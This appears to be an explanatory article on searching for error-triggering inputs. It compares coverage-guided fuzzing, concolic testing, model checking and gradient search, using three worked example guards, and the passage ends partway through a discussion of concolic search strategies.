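# Searching for inputs that trigger errors: concolic testing, model checking and guided random search, compared with gradient search in neural networks

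## What it means to reach an error line

Software testing, hardware verification and the study of neural networks all involve searching for an input that puts a system into a state its designers wanted to rule out, or for good reason to believe that no such input exists. Trying every input is rarely practical. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine that ran a billion of them per second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

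Programmers and chip designers have three established ways to search for inputs that trigger errors. Fuzzing runs the system on many generated inputs, and more refined fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and mutate them further. Concolic testing runs a program on an ordinary input, records the conditions the run met, then changes those conditions and solves them to get the next input. Model checking explores every state of a system, or of a simplified model that includes all the system's behaviours. Neural networks allow a fourth method, gradient search, which calculates how small changes to the input affect the output and follows that slope.

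### Inputs, states and paths

An input is whatever a system reads from outside, such as the arguments of a function, the bytes of a file, or the signals on a chip's pins at each clock tick. A state is everything the system holds in memory at one moment. For a program, this means the value of every variable and the current position in the code. A path is the sequence of statements that one run follows, and many inputs can produce the same path.

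*Software Verification* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2017) gives a small example program with an error line, a statement that no run should reach. The program reads an integer x, copies it into y, and reads a second number. If the second number is not zero, the program adds 1 to x; otherwise it adds 1 to y. Then, if x > y, it calls an error function. That call is the error line, and x > y is its guard, the condition that must hold for execution to reach it. The inputs 43 and 1 lead to the error because x becomes 44 while y stays at 43. A concrete input or sequence of inputs that reaches the error line is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the program.

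### Turning safety into reachability

People often want to check that a program's array accesses stay within bounds, or that a balance never goes negative. These are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and a standard rewriting turns them into questions about whether a run can reach an error line. *Software Model Checking* (Jhala and Majumdar, 2009) describes this rewriting for assertions, which are conditions that a programmer writes into the code and expects to hold whenever execution reaches them. An assertion of P becomes "if not P, call `reach_error`", and the assertion can fail exactly when some run reaches the call. For example, one program in the SV-Benchmarks collection counts a variable `a` up to 6 in a loop and then runs `if(!(a == 6)) reach_error();`. A yearly competition for verification tools bases many of its tasks on calls to this function.

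The rewriting works because a safety violation always shows up after finitely many steps. "The server eventually replies" is instead a liveness property. A run that violates it goes on forever without a reply, so no line marks the moment of failure.

In a chip design, a monitor signal takes the place of the error line. The designer adds logic that drives this signal high when the forbidden condition holds. *Btor2MLIR* (2023) shows a four-bit counter in both Verilog, a hardware language, and Btor2, a simpler format for verification tools. In the Verilog version, an assertion states that the counter's output is never 15. In the Btor2 version, a comparison with 15 feeds a signal marked "bad". The counter starts at 0 and rises by one per clock cycle, so the signal goes high after 15 cycles.

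Ates, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Hardware and Software Analysis with Btor2C*, go further and translate such circuits into C programs. Their example circuit has a three-bit state that starts at 0. Each cycle adds an external input to the state and subtracts 1, and the bad signal goes high when the state equals 7. The C version is an endless loop that reads an input, computes the next state and calls an error line if the state is 7. An input of 0 in the first cycle is enough to trigger the error, since 0 + 0 − 1 wraps round to 7 in three bits. For both the circuit and the program, the reachability question is whether some sequence of inputs leads the system to a given state or line.

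### Finding one input and proving there is none

A single input that reaches an error line proves that the line is reachable, whereas proving it unreachable requires ruling out every input. Godefroid's *Higher-Order Test Generation* distinguishes test generation, which tries to prove that some path has a property, from traditional verification, which tries to prove that all paths do.

"Sound" and "complete" describe how far one can trust a method, and their meanings depend on whether the method is used for verification or bug finding. The first row below gives Jhala and Majumdar's definitions for verification, and the second applies the same pattern to bug finding.

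| Aim | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that no input reaches the error line | If the method returns "safe", the line is unreachable | If the line is unreachable, the method returns "safe" |
| Find an input that reaches the error line | If the method reports an input, that input reaches the line | If some input reaches the line, the method reports one |

An unsound verifier misses errors, whereas an unsound bug finder raises false alarms. This difference often confuses readers who meet the terms in different literatures. Meyer explains in *Soundness and Completeness* that the two notions depend on which cases count as violations, so reversing that decision swaps them. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a verifier that rejects every program is sound because it never passes a faulty one, but nobody would use it.

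Methods that must give something up usually approximate what the system can do. An over-approximation covers everything the system can do and perhaps some things it can't, so if it contains no error, the system has none. An under-approximation covers only things the system can do, perhaps leaving some out, so any error in it is real. *Outcome Logic* (2023) draws this contrast between two systems of formal proof. In Hoare logic, the classical system for proving programs correct, a proof guarantees that every run of the program behaves correctly. In incorrectness logic, which Peter O'Hearn proposed for reasoning about bugs, a proof that a bug exists guarantees that some run reaches it. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, a verifier reports either "program might be wrong" or "program is right", while a bug-finding tool reports either "program is wrong" or "program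 might be right".

Soundness is easy to ensure in bug finding, because running the program on the proposed input shows whether it reaches the line. A claim of safety can't be checked this quickly.

### Three guarded error lines

Three small cases, in C-like notation, will serve to compare the methods.

```c
// Guard A: arithmetic. x is an unsigned 32-bit integer.
if (3*x + 7 == 1000) reach_error();

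// Guard B: a counter. next_bit() reads one input bit per step.
count = 0;
for (;;) {
    if (next_bit() == 1) count = count + 1;
    else count = 0;
    if (count == 1000) reach_error();
}

// Guard C: a cryptographic hash. y is 64 bytes long, K is a constant.
if (hash(y) == K) reach_error();
```

Guard A represents conditions that only a rare value satisfies. Its only solution is x = 331, even with 32-bit wraparound, because multiplying by the odd number 3 never takes two different 32-bit values to the same result. A random x therefore has a 1 in 2³² chance of passing the guard, about one in 4.3 billion. An ACM Queue article on fuzzing gives the same odds for a similar function, which fails when x + 3 equals 13. But the relation between input and guard is simple, so anyone who can read the line can work backwards to find x.

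Guard B represents a deep state, which the system reaches only after many correct steps in a row. Each step reads a 0 or a 1, so no single input value is rare. The shortest counterexample is 1,000 ones in a row, and a 0 after the 999th sends the counter back to the start. A random string of 1,000 bits has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being the right one. But the system is tiny, since the counter takes only 1,001 different values, from 0 to 1,000. As a chip, it would need one input pin, a ten-bit register and a monitor signal that goes high at 1,000.

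Guard C stands for an unstructured relation. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a short string of, say, 256 bits, and cryptographers design it so that the output gives no useful hint about the input. Changing one bit of y changes about half the bits of the hash, in no pattern that anyone can exploit. There are 2⁵¹² possible values of y and only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so if the function spreads its outputs evenly, about 2²⁵⁶ inputs match any given K. But each guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, and a near miss doesn't help with the next guess.

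Because K is a constant, a tester can satisfy guard C only by changing y. Godefroid discusses a similar-looking guard, x == hash(y), in which x is a second input. A tester can satisfy that guard by running the program once, reading the value of hash(y) and setting x to match.

### Why no method wins everywhere

Reachability is undecidable for general programs, which can be shown by reducing the halting problem to it. If we write a program's input into its code and add an error line after its last statement, execution reaches that line exactly when the original program halts. A tool that decided reachability for every program would therefore also decide whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Jhala and Majumdar conclude that no verification algorithm is both sound and complete for all programs.

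If an error line is reachable, a systematic search will eventually find it. The search runs the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then three for three, and so on, until some run reaches the line. If the line is unreachable, this search never ends. Meyer points out that the theorem rules out a general analyser that is always right, but allows analysers that answer correctly for very large classes of programs.

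Real machines have finite memory, and for finite systems reachability is decidable. An algorithm can start from the initial states, add every state that one step can lead to, and repeat until it finds no new states. If the resulting list contains no error state, none is reachable. Jhala and Majumdar work through a program with two threads that share a lock and a variable. Counting positions and values, it has 96 conceivable states, of which 13 are reachable. None of those 13 has both threads past the lock at once, which proves that the program can never reach such a state.

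A chip with n bits of registers has up to 2ⁿ states, so 100 bits allow about 10³⁰. Jhala and Majumdar call this state explosion and count it among the biggest obstacles to practical model checking. The counterexample can also be extremely long. The four-bit counter above needs 15 cycles to reach its bad state, while a 64-bit version needs 2⁶⁴ − 1, even though its description is hardly longer. Reachability for such circuits is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

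Even for a fixed piece of logic with some inputs, one output, and no loops or memory, it is hard to determine whether any input can make the output 1. Checking a proposed input is fast, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, as Stephen Cook showed in 1971 for the closely related problem of satisfying a logical formula. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions can be checked quickly, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

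Guards A and C both belong to this loop-free class, since a hash of a fixed-length input unrolls into a fixed, if long, series of operations. School algebra solves A, but nobody knows a practical attack on C if the hash is good. The worst-case theorem is therefore a poor guide to how hard a particular guard is, which depends on the guard's structure. A method loses its speed advantage when the structure it relies on is missing, as when it needs simple equations and the equations are a hash, or needs a small set of states and there are too many to list.

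### What a constraint solver does

Several of the methods use a constraint solver for the hard part of their work. A constraint solver is a program that takes a formula with unknowns and either returns values that make it true or reports that none exist. A SAT solver handles formulas whose unknowns are true or false. In the usual design, it picks an unknown, tries a value, and works out everything that this choice forces. If the consequences contradict each other, it traces the contradiction to the choices responsible, adds a condition that rules out that combination, and backs up. These added conditions make it much better than trial and error, because each can eliminate a huge number of assignments without the solver having to try them. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver accepts richer formulas, with integers, arrays or fixed-width machine words. It may translate the arithmetic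 into true-or-false logic, bit by bit, or use a SAT solver for the logical structure and specialised procedures to check whether the arithmetic is consistent.

The choice of theory can change whether a solver reports an error as reachable. In Beyer and Lemberger's program, when the second number is 0, y becomes x + 1, and the error requires x > x + 1. This has no solution over the ordinary whole numbers, so the solver reports the error on that path as unreachable. Over 32-bit signed integers that wrap around, x = 2,147,483,647 is a solution, because adding 1 gives −2,147,483,648. The C standard leaves such overflow undefined, so a verification tool needs a rule for handling it. Solvers also run out of time, and for some theories, such as that of whole-number equations in which unknowns are multiplied together, no solver can answer every case.

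### A neural network as a program

A neural network is also a program, but an unusual one: it consists almost entirely of arithmetic. In a simple case it takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁), then s = W₂h + b₂.

Training sets the numbers in the tables W₁ and W₂ and the lists b₁ and b₂, and max(0, ·) replaces negative entries with zero. Larger networks repeat such steps many times. The output s is a list of scores, perhaps one for each category of object, and the program picks the category with the highest score.

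Hardly any of a neural network's computation depends on branches. Every input runs through the same multiplications and additions, so tracking which lines of code have run reveals very little about mistakes, which appear in the network's scores. One can still write an error line with a guard such as "the score for 'dog' exceeds the score for 'cat'" and restrict the input to small changes of a particular cat picture. But this guard compares two numbers that change gradually as the pixels do.

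For a score s and input components x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the rates of change ∂s/∂x₁, ∂s/∂x₂, …, ∂s/∂xₙ therefore exist except at the kinks where an argument of max(0, ·) is exactly zero. Together they form the gradient, which standard software computes in a single calculation. A tester can use the gradient of "dog" minus "cat" to see which pixels to brighten or darken to move closer to the error, even though the current picture does not yet trigger it. The truth value of an ordinary guard has no such slope to follow. Guard A, for example, is true at x = 331 and false at every other value.

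## Guided random search, or fuzzing

Fuzzing takes its name from Fuzz, a program that Barton Miller and his colleagues built around 1990 to test how reliable the standard Unix tools were. Fuzz fed the tools random inputs and recorded any crashes. Testers call this blackbox fuzzing because it uses no information about the code of the program being tested.

### What blind guessing costs

Satisfying guard A (3x + 7 = 1000) takes 4.3 billion tries on average, or five days at 10,000 runs per second. The chance of success is about 63% within five days and 95% within 15 days. A hundred machines would cut the average to 72 minutes.

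Guard B needs 1,000 ones in a row. Let Eₙ be the average number of random bits it takes to see n ones in a row. After n − 1 ones in a row, the next bit completes the run half the time, and otherwise the count starts again from zero. So Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ, which simplifies to Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2. Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14 and in general 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For n = 1,000, the average is 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 2 bits, a number with 302 digits. A computer a million times faster would cut only six digits from the running time. Guard C needs about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, a number with 78 digits.

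### How coverage guides the search

A blackbox fuzzer learns nothing from a try that almost worked. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michal Zalewski wrote, became popular by keeping some of those tries and building on them. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* describes the original design, which later fuzzers have changed in detail but still resemble. The search runs in a loop:

1. Load the seeds, which are example inputs from the user, into a queue. An empty file will do.
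2. Take the next input from the queue and cut out any parts that make no difference to the program's path.
3. Make many altered copies of it.
4. Run the program on each copy and record which jumps the run takes through the code.
5. Save the copy if it crashes the program. Add it to the queue if it shows new behaviour, and otherwise throw it away. Then return to step 2.

The alterations, or mutations, start out systematic. AFL flips each bit in turn, adds and subtracts small integers, and writes in values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the largest integer. It then stacks several random changes, including inserting and deleting blocks, and splices different inputs together. Short files help because a random change is more likely to hit a byte that matters.

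To measure behaviour, AFL adds a few instructions to the program when it is compiled. Each basic block, a stretch of code that always runs from start to end, gets a random number. On entering a block, the program does roughly this:

```c
slot = this_block ^ previous_block;   // ^ combines the two numbers
table[slot] = table[slot] + 1;
previous_block = this_block >> 1;     // shift by one bit
```

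Each slot therefore counts how often the program makes one particular jump, or edge, from one block to another. The shift ensures that jumps from A to B and from B to A are counted in different slots. The table has only 65,536 slots, so some edges share one. About 7% of edges share a slot in a program with 10,000 branches, and 30% in one with 50,000.

AFL keeps an input if its run takes an edge that no earlier run took. It also sorts the number of times a run takes each edge into buckets (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more) and keeps an input that reaches a new bucket for any edge. Going from one pass through a loop to two therefore counts as new, but going from 47 to 48 doesn't. AFL is designed to ignore whether the path as a whole is new, because a program with a loop can have a practically endless number of distinct paths, and a queue with one input for each would soon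 be useless.

Zalewski measured the effect on GNU patch, which applies lists of changes ("diffs") to files. The search started from a dummy text file that reached 156 blocks.

| Guidance | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best input generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, similar number of runs | 228 | 265 | First 4 bytes of a diff |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 | Almost valid diff |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | Valid diff with one chunk |
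| New edges and hit counts | 1,765 | 2,597 | Valid diff with four chunks |

These results come from one program and a single pass over the queue, but the gap is large, and the last column shows why. The fuzzer had no description of the diff format. It built a diff piece by piece because the parser runs different code for each piece it recognises.

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, describes a small program that crashes on the input "bad!" and checks the four characters in four nested conditions. A random four-character string has a 1 in 2³² chance of causing the crash, the same odds as guard A. But a fuzzer that keeps each input that matches one more character has to find only one character at a time. A mutation that replaces one of the four characters with a random one has a ¼ × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching the next one. Four such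 steps take about 4,096 tries, which is less than half a second at 10,000 runs per second.

Guard A has no such steps. It makes one comparison, so x = 330 and x = 4,000,000 produce the same coverage. A fuzzer that starts from four zero bytes still has much better odds than 1 in 2³², because 331 is small enough that its two upper bytes are zero. Two random byte replacements set the other two bytes correctly about once in 524,000 tries. The fuzzer would not have this advantage if all four bytes of the solution were arbitrary.

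Guard B gives AFL some feedback, but it is slightly inaccurate. Suppose `next_bit()` reads a file, eight bits to the byte. The slot for `count = count + 1` then counts all the ones in the file, whether or not they are consecutive. A file in which every byte is 255 contains only ones, and AFL can lengthen it by copying blocks. At one, two, four and sixteen bytes, the number of ones reaches a new bucket, so AFL keeps those files. The last bucket starts at 128 ones. The slot holds only eight bits and returns to zero at 256, so a file with 900 ones gives AFL no new feedback beyond a file with 128.

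The error needs 125 bytes of ones, almost eight times what the last rewarded file contains. AFL can stack mutations, so it could double the block of ones three times in a single step and plausibly reach the error line in a practical time, whereas guessing the bits at random would take a number of tries with 302 digits. This depends on the required input being repetitive. If the guard required 1,000 bits in an irregular order, copying blocks would hardly help.

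Coverage doesn't help the fuzzer get past guard C. A typical hash function runs the same instructions on every input of a given length, so all failed guesses of that length produce the same coverage.

### Spending effort on rare paths

AFL also wastes much of its time on inputs that reveal little new behavior. When Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury ran it for ten minutes on `nm`, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, about 10% of the paths received between 1,000 and 100,000 test inputs each, and 30% received just one. Most mutations of a structured file make it invalid, and invalid files tend to reach the same few error-handling routines.

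They model fuzzing as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states are paths, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that mutating the input for path i gives an input for path j. Finding path j from there takes 1/pᵢⱼ mutations on average. The fuzzer can't know this number in advance, so their tool AFLFast starts with a small budget and increases it. Each time it picks the input for path i, it makes this many copies:

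p(i) = min( (α(i)/β) × 2^s(i) / f(i), M )

Here α(i) is the budget AFL would have given input i, β is a constant that keeps early budgets low, s(i) is how many times the fuzzer has already picked the input, f(i) is how many test inputs have followed its path, and M is the maximum budget. An input's budget therefore doubles each time it is picked, but is smaller when many test inputs have followed the same path. In the "bad!" example, a fixed budget of 2¹⁶ copies per turn uses about 262,000 tries, while a closely related doubling schedule uses 4,096.

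In eight 24-hour runs on `nm`, each starting from an empty file, AFLFast found six vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL did not find. A team in a US government hacking contest tested both fuzzers on the contest's 150 benchmark programs, and AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster than AFL on average. AFLFast found seven errors that AFL missed, but missed four that AFL found in one run.

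AFLFast doesn't change the mutations, so every pᵢⱼ stays the same, and AFL should find the same bugs given enough time. For the same reason, a power schedule barely helps with guard A or C, where the difficulty is a single improbable step and there are no paths that many inputs already take to avoid.

### Steering toward a chosen line

Coverage guidance spreads the search over the whole program, but a tester often cares about one line, such as a recently changed one. Böhme, Pham and colleagues built AFLGo for this case in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*. Before fuzzing starts, AFLGo computes how many jumps and function calls separate each block from the target. An input's distance is the average distance of the blocks the program passes through when run on that input, and AFLGo rescales it to a number d between 0 and 1.

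AFLGo then gives more mutations to closer inputs, but it does so gradually because the shortest route may be a dead end. It uses simulated annealing, in which a "temperature" T starts at 1 and falls as T = 20^(−t/tₓ), where t is the time elapsed and the user chooses tₓ. AFLGo multiplies AFL's usual number of mutations by 2^(10(p − 0.5)), where p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T. This factor starts at 1 for every input and eventually approaches 32 for the closest inputs and 1/32 for the most distant.

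Their best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that allowed attackers to read up to 64 kilobytes of private memory at a time. AFLGo, when aimed at the code change that introduced the flaw, found it in 19 minutes on average over 30 runs. Katch, a tool that relies on a constraint solver, failed to find it in a day. This result is little evidence about whether steering helps, because the experiment set tₓ to 20 hours. By the formula above, even the closest inputs were getting only about 18% more mutations after 19 minutes than AFL would have given them. In direct comparisons with AFL, which are better evidence, AFLGo reached its targets 3 to 11 times faster in the image library LibPNG, and 1.5 to 2 times faster in Binutils, the collection that includes `nm`.

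That advantage has disappeared on newer fuzzers. In *LIBAFLGO*, Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025) rebuilt AFLGo's method on top of LibAFL, a modern fuzzing library, and compared it with LibAFL alone. They used 40 pairings of a known bug with a test program, and ran each pairing 16 times, for 24 hours each time. Steering found the bug significantly sooner in one pairing and significantly later in six. In three of those six, the bug took so little time to find that a slightly longer build was enough to cause the delay, but in two the delay was several hours. More recent directed fuzzers did worse overall than AFLGo's original method, partly because their analysis of the code could add hours to the build.

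Distance in jumps is also the wrong measure for all three guards. In guard A, every value of x reaches the comparison, which is one jump from the error line, so all values are equally close. In guard B, both arms of the inner condition are equally far from the error line, so a zero after 999 ones does not increase the distance. A different family of methods, which treats testing as numerical optimisation, measures how close the compared numbers are.

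### Getting past exact comparisons

Guard A defeats coverage guidance because a partly correct value reaches no new code. One remedy is to split the comparison into smaller ones. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*, a 2016 announcement on AFL's mailing list, introduced a compiler step that rewrites comparisons so that AFL can work out the constant by itself. According to Android's *laf-intel instrumentation*, the step can turn comparisons of long integers into chains of shorter ones, and can split text comparisons and `switch` statements similarly. The number 1,000 is stored as the bytes 232, 3, 0 and 0, from lowest to highest. With one check per byte, each match takes a new edge and AFL keeps the input, as with "bad!".

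The checks compare bytes of 3x + 7 rather than bytes of x, but this hardly slows the search if they start with the lowest byte. Carries only move to higher bytes, so the lowest byte of 3x + 7 depends only on the lowest byte of x. Setting that byte of x to 75 makes the lowest byte of the result 232, setting the next byte to 1 makes the next byte of the result 3, and the remaining bytes of x must be zero. The search then takes about 4,096 tries instead of five days of guessing. Checks that start with the highest byte are harder to satisfy, because a value of x that passes the first few may need changes in several bytes at once to pass the last.

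Splitting also helps a little with guard B. When the current run of ones reaches 232, the lowest byte of `count` matches, which produces a new edge. Unlike the hit counts, this edge rewards consecutive ones. It also registers progress at a file size of 29 bytes, whereas the hit-count buckets stop showing progress at 16 bytes.

On guard C, the fuzzer would keep an input whose hash happens to match the first byte of K, but keeping it doesn't improve the next guess, so the search still takes 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

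The other remedy is to copy the constant straight into the input. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that programs often compare parts of the input with other values after hardly changing them. Suppose four bytes of a file hold an unusual number, and the program compares that number with another during the run. The unusual number in the comparison probably came from those four bytes, so the fuzzer overwrites them with the other value and tries again. This needs neither source code nor a constraint solver, and it can pass a check on a 32-bit "magic number" at the start of a file in a few runs.

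Guard A doesn't fit this pattern. If x is 5, the program compares 22 with 1,000, but the file contains no 22 to replace. Copying 1,000 into x would make the program compare 3,007 with 1,000. Guard B's `count` isn't in the file either, so it can't be overwritten.

Copying works on Godefroid's guard x == hash(y) because the fuzzer can read the hash during a run and set x to match. Many file formats contain checksums of this kind, and *REDQUEEN* solves them automatically, even when one checksum covers another. Copying fails on guard C, which has no such x to set, and writing K into y produces a different hash. When both splitting and copying fail, some fuzzers pass the comparison to a constraint solver.

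### Why more machines find few new bugs

Renting more computers is an obvious alternative to improving the fuzzer. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much this helps, using more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran LibFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer from Google, for six hours on each of 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, with four repetitions, and on 25 benchmark programs with known vulnerabilities, with 20 repetitions. They also ran AFL on six larger programs for four days or more.

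To simulate twice as many machines, the study halved all the times in its logs. This assumes that machines share each discovery instantly and without overhead, so real clusters would do worse. In a small trial, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their queues scaled little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

Even on these generous terms, each doubling of the machines added only a roughly constant number of new bugs. A straight line fitted to the number of additional bugs against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation. Coverage followed the same pattern or a worse one. On Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 machines covered no more in 45 minutes than eight did. By contrast, 512 machines needed less than a minute to find what one machine found in almost six hours. This last result follows directly from dividing the times by 512, but it is also expected,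 since guard A showed the same proportional gain.

The two results fit together once one considers how much bugs differ in rarity. If bug i turns up with chance pᵢ on each random input, the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Each term stays near zero until n approaches 1/pᵢ, then climbs quickly to one. If one bug turns up once in a million inputs, another once in two million, a third once in four million, and so on, each doubling of the number of inputs reveals roughly one more bug. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs with rarities spread in this way and got nearly straight lines like those in their data. The law would not hold if all bugs were equally rare or only one remained.

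In one illustration, Google stops finding bugs on 25,000 machines, rents 100 times as many (2.5 million) for a month, and finds five more. To find another five in a month, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines. But a short run on one machine will find most of the easy bugs in a program that nobody has fuzzed before.

Their formula also shows why the refinements above can help more than adding machines. More machines increase n, whereas a better mutation or a finer measure of progress can raise the chance of reaching a particular bug. For guard A, splitting the comparison cut the work by a factor of about a million, which would take about a million machines to match.

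### Large-scale fuzzing and AI-written harnesses

By 2020, according to Böhme and Falk, Google was fuzzing its own software and open-source projects continuously on more than 25,000 machines. It had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, the open-source part of this effort, keeps running as the projects change, so it can also catch bugs that programmers have just introduced.

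Few academic refinements have made it into production tools. Directed fuzzing, for example, remains rare there despite many papers. Geretto and colleagues count REDQUEEN's value copying among the essential refinements, and both AFL++ and LibAFL include a version of it. MOPT, which has also been adopted, tracks how often each kind of mutation produces something new and uses the more productive kinds more often. Modern fuzzers also save time by calling the tested function repeatedly within one process, whereas AFL started a fresh copy of the program for every input. Testers usually compile the program with a sanitizer as well, which adds checks that crash the program at errors that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as an invalid memory access.

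Before fuzzing can start, someone has to write a harness, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the function under test. This can take hours for a function with complicated arguments. The harness also limits what the search can find, since fuzzing can't reach code that the harness never calls. For their benchmark, Geretto and colleagues considered 138 possible pairings of a harness with a known bug. LibAFL triggered the bug in only 40 of these pairings, with ten week-long runs per harness. In many of the others, the harness could not reach the bug.

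Language models now write some of these harnesses. In Google's system for OSS-Fuzz, a model drafts the code, tries to compile it, fixes any compiler errors, and then runs the fuzzer briefly to see whether the harness works. A crash at that stage may only mean that the harness calls the function incorrectly, so a person or another model has to check whether the bug is in the harness or in the code being tested. Google reported in November 2024 that fuzzing with AI-written and AI-improved harnesses had found 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects. One of them, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and the existing human-written harnesses could not reach it.

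## Concolic testing

Symbolic execution, which King (1976) described in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, works out from a program's code which inputs follow which path, whereas a fuzzer has to run an input to find its path. It runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. If the input x has the symbolic value α, then after `y = 3*x + 7` the variable y holds the formula 3α + 7. At an `if`, the condition becomes a statement about α. When both outcomes are possible, the execution splits into two copies, each with its own path condition, the set of constraints an input must meet to follow that path. One copy adds the condition to its path condition, and the other adds the negation. Solving a path condition gives an ordinary input that takes the path. King's system, EFFIGY, handled small programs with integer variables and let the user choose which copy to follow at a split. King warned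 that for most programs the splitting never ends.

### Run, record, negate, solve

Concolic testing, short for "concrete and symbolic", attaches the formulas to a real run. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen introduced the method in 2005 with a tool for C programs, *DART*. In the same year, Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005) extended it to pointers and linked data in *CUTE*, which gave the method its name. Both tools repeat the same loop:

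1. Run the program on a concrete input, which is random the first time.
2. During the run, keep a formula for every variable that depends on the input. At each branch, record the condition that held. Together these conditions form the path condition.
3. Pick one branch. Keep the conditions before it, negate its own condition and drop the later ones.
4. Give the result to a constraint solver. If there is no solution, pick another branch.
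5. If there is a solution, use it as the next input, leaving unchanged any part of the old input that the formula doesn't mention. Run the program, check that it takes the predicted branch, and return to step 2.

Concolic testing needs one solver call to get past guard A, while guessing took five days on average. If the first input is x = 5, the program compares 22 with 1,000, and the path condition is 3x + 7 ≠ 1000. The negated condition, 3x + 7 = 1000, has the solution x = 331, so the second run reaches the error line.

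In *Grey-box Concolic Testing on Binary Code*, Choi, Jang and colleagues timed several tools on a similar program, which crashes if 2x + 1 = 31337 and the next four characters are "Bad!". KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, found the crash in 0.32 seconds. AFL with split comparisons took 430 seconds. AFL without them, AFLFast and AFLGo did not find the crash within an hour.

The loop can also build data structures. One example function in *CUTE* takes a number x and a pointer to a list. It fails if x is positive, the list exists, its first cell contains 2x + 1, and that cell points back to itself. CUTE starts with x = 236 and no list. Its second run supplies a cell, the third puts the right number in it, and the fourth links the cell to itself and triggers the error. In SGLIB, a published C library of data structures, CUTE found a crash after 140 runs and an infinite loop after 193, each in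 about a second.

### When the solver can't handle the code

Real programs contain operations that a solver can't handle and calls to library code that the tool can't analyse. Classical symbolic execution can't get past these points. A concolic tool also runs the program on concrete inputs, so it can replace the formula with the actual value from that run. This is called concretisation.

Suppose a branch requires x·y = 6 and the solver can't handle the product of two unknowns. If x was 2 in the last run, CUTE can replace x with 2 and solve 2y = 6. But if x was 4, 4y = 6 has no whole-number solution, and CUTE misses valid inputs such as x = 2, y = 3.

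Concretisation can also make a prediction wrong. An example program in *DART* first tests whether x³ > 0. DART's solver can't handle this test, so it adds nothing to the path condition. If x³ is positive, the program fails when x > 0 and y = 10. Otherwise it would fail if x > 0 and y = 20, but x can't be positive on that branch. If the first random x is negative, DART solves for x > 0 and y = 20, but the next run takes the other branch at the first test. DART detects this mismatch, called a divergence, and starts again with a new random input. About half of all random inputs have a positive x, and from one of those DART needs a single solver call to find the real error.

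DART records whether it has ever concretised in a way that could lose solutions. If it has not, and it runs out of new paths, it has proved that no input reaches an error line, assuming that every run of the program ends.

Concretisation works best on Godefroid's guard x == hash(y). The tool replaces hash(y) with h, its value for the current y, and solves x = h. Because this formula doesn't contain y, the tool leaves y unchanged, and the next run passes the guard.

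Guard C, hash(y) == K, has no such workaround. If the tool replaces the hash with its current value, the condition compares two constants, leaving no input to solve for. If the tool keeps the formula, the solver has to invert the hash, so it times out and the tool moves on to another branch.

### Too many paths

Guard B's constraints are easy for the solver. Suppose the first input is 1,000 zeros. The program tests each bit, so the path condition is b₁ ≠ 1, b₂ ≠ 1, and so on up to b₁₀₀₀ ≠ 1. To negate any one of these conditions, the solver only has to set that bit to 1.

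On any one path, the program only adds 1 to `count` or sets it to 0, so `count` is always a plain number, not a formula. The condition `count == 1000` therefore contains no input variable, and the tool can't negate it and solve for an input as it did for guard A. It can only make the condition true by changing the outcomes of the bit tests, and 1,000 bits allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths.

*DART* measured the same growth on a 400-line C version of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which lets two parties check each other's identity over a network. With a realistic model of an attacker, exploring every path took 5 runs for one message, 85 for two and 6,260 for three. With four messages, DART found a known attack after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes. It then found an error, unknown to the programmer, in the code meant to prevent the attack. So exhaustive search can be worthwhile, but at this rate of growth a fifth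 or sixth message would have been impractical.

One way to reduce the number of paths is to test each function separately. Godefroid's *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* proposed summarising what each function does on each of its paths and reusing the summary wherever the program calls the function. If a program calls a function with ten paths five times, there can be 100,000 combinations of paths, but only ten paths need summarising. The solver then has to handle longer formulas. This wouldn't help with guard B, whose loop carries `count` from each step to the next.

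### Choosing which branch to change

The search strategy is the rule for picking a branch in step 3. DART and CUTE used depth-first search, which changes the last branch that still has an untried side. On guard B, it tries all 2⁹⁹⁹ inputs that start with 0 before it changes the first bit.

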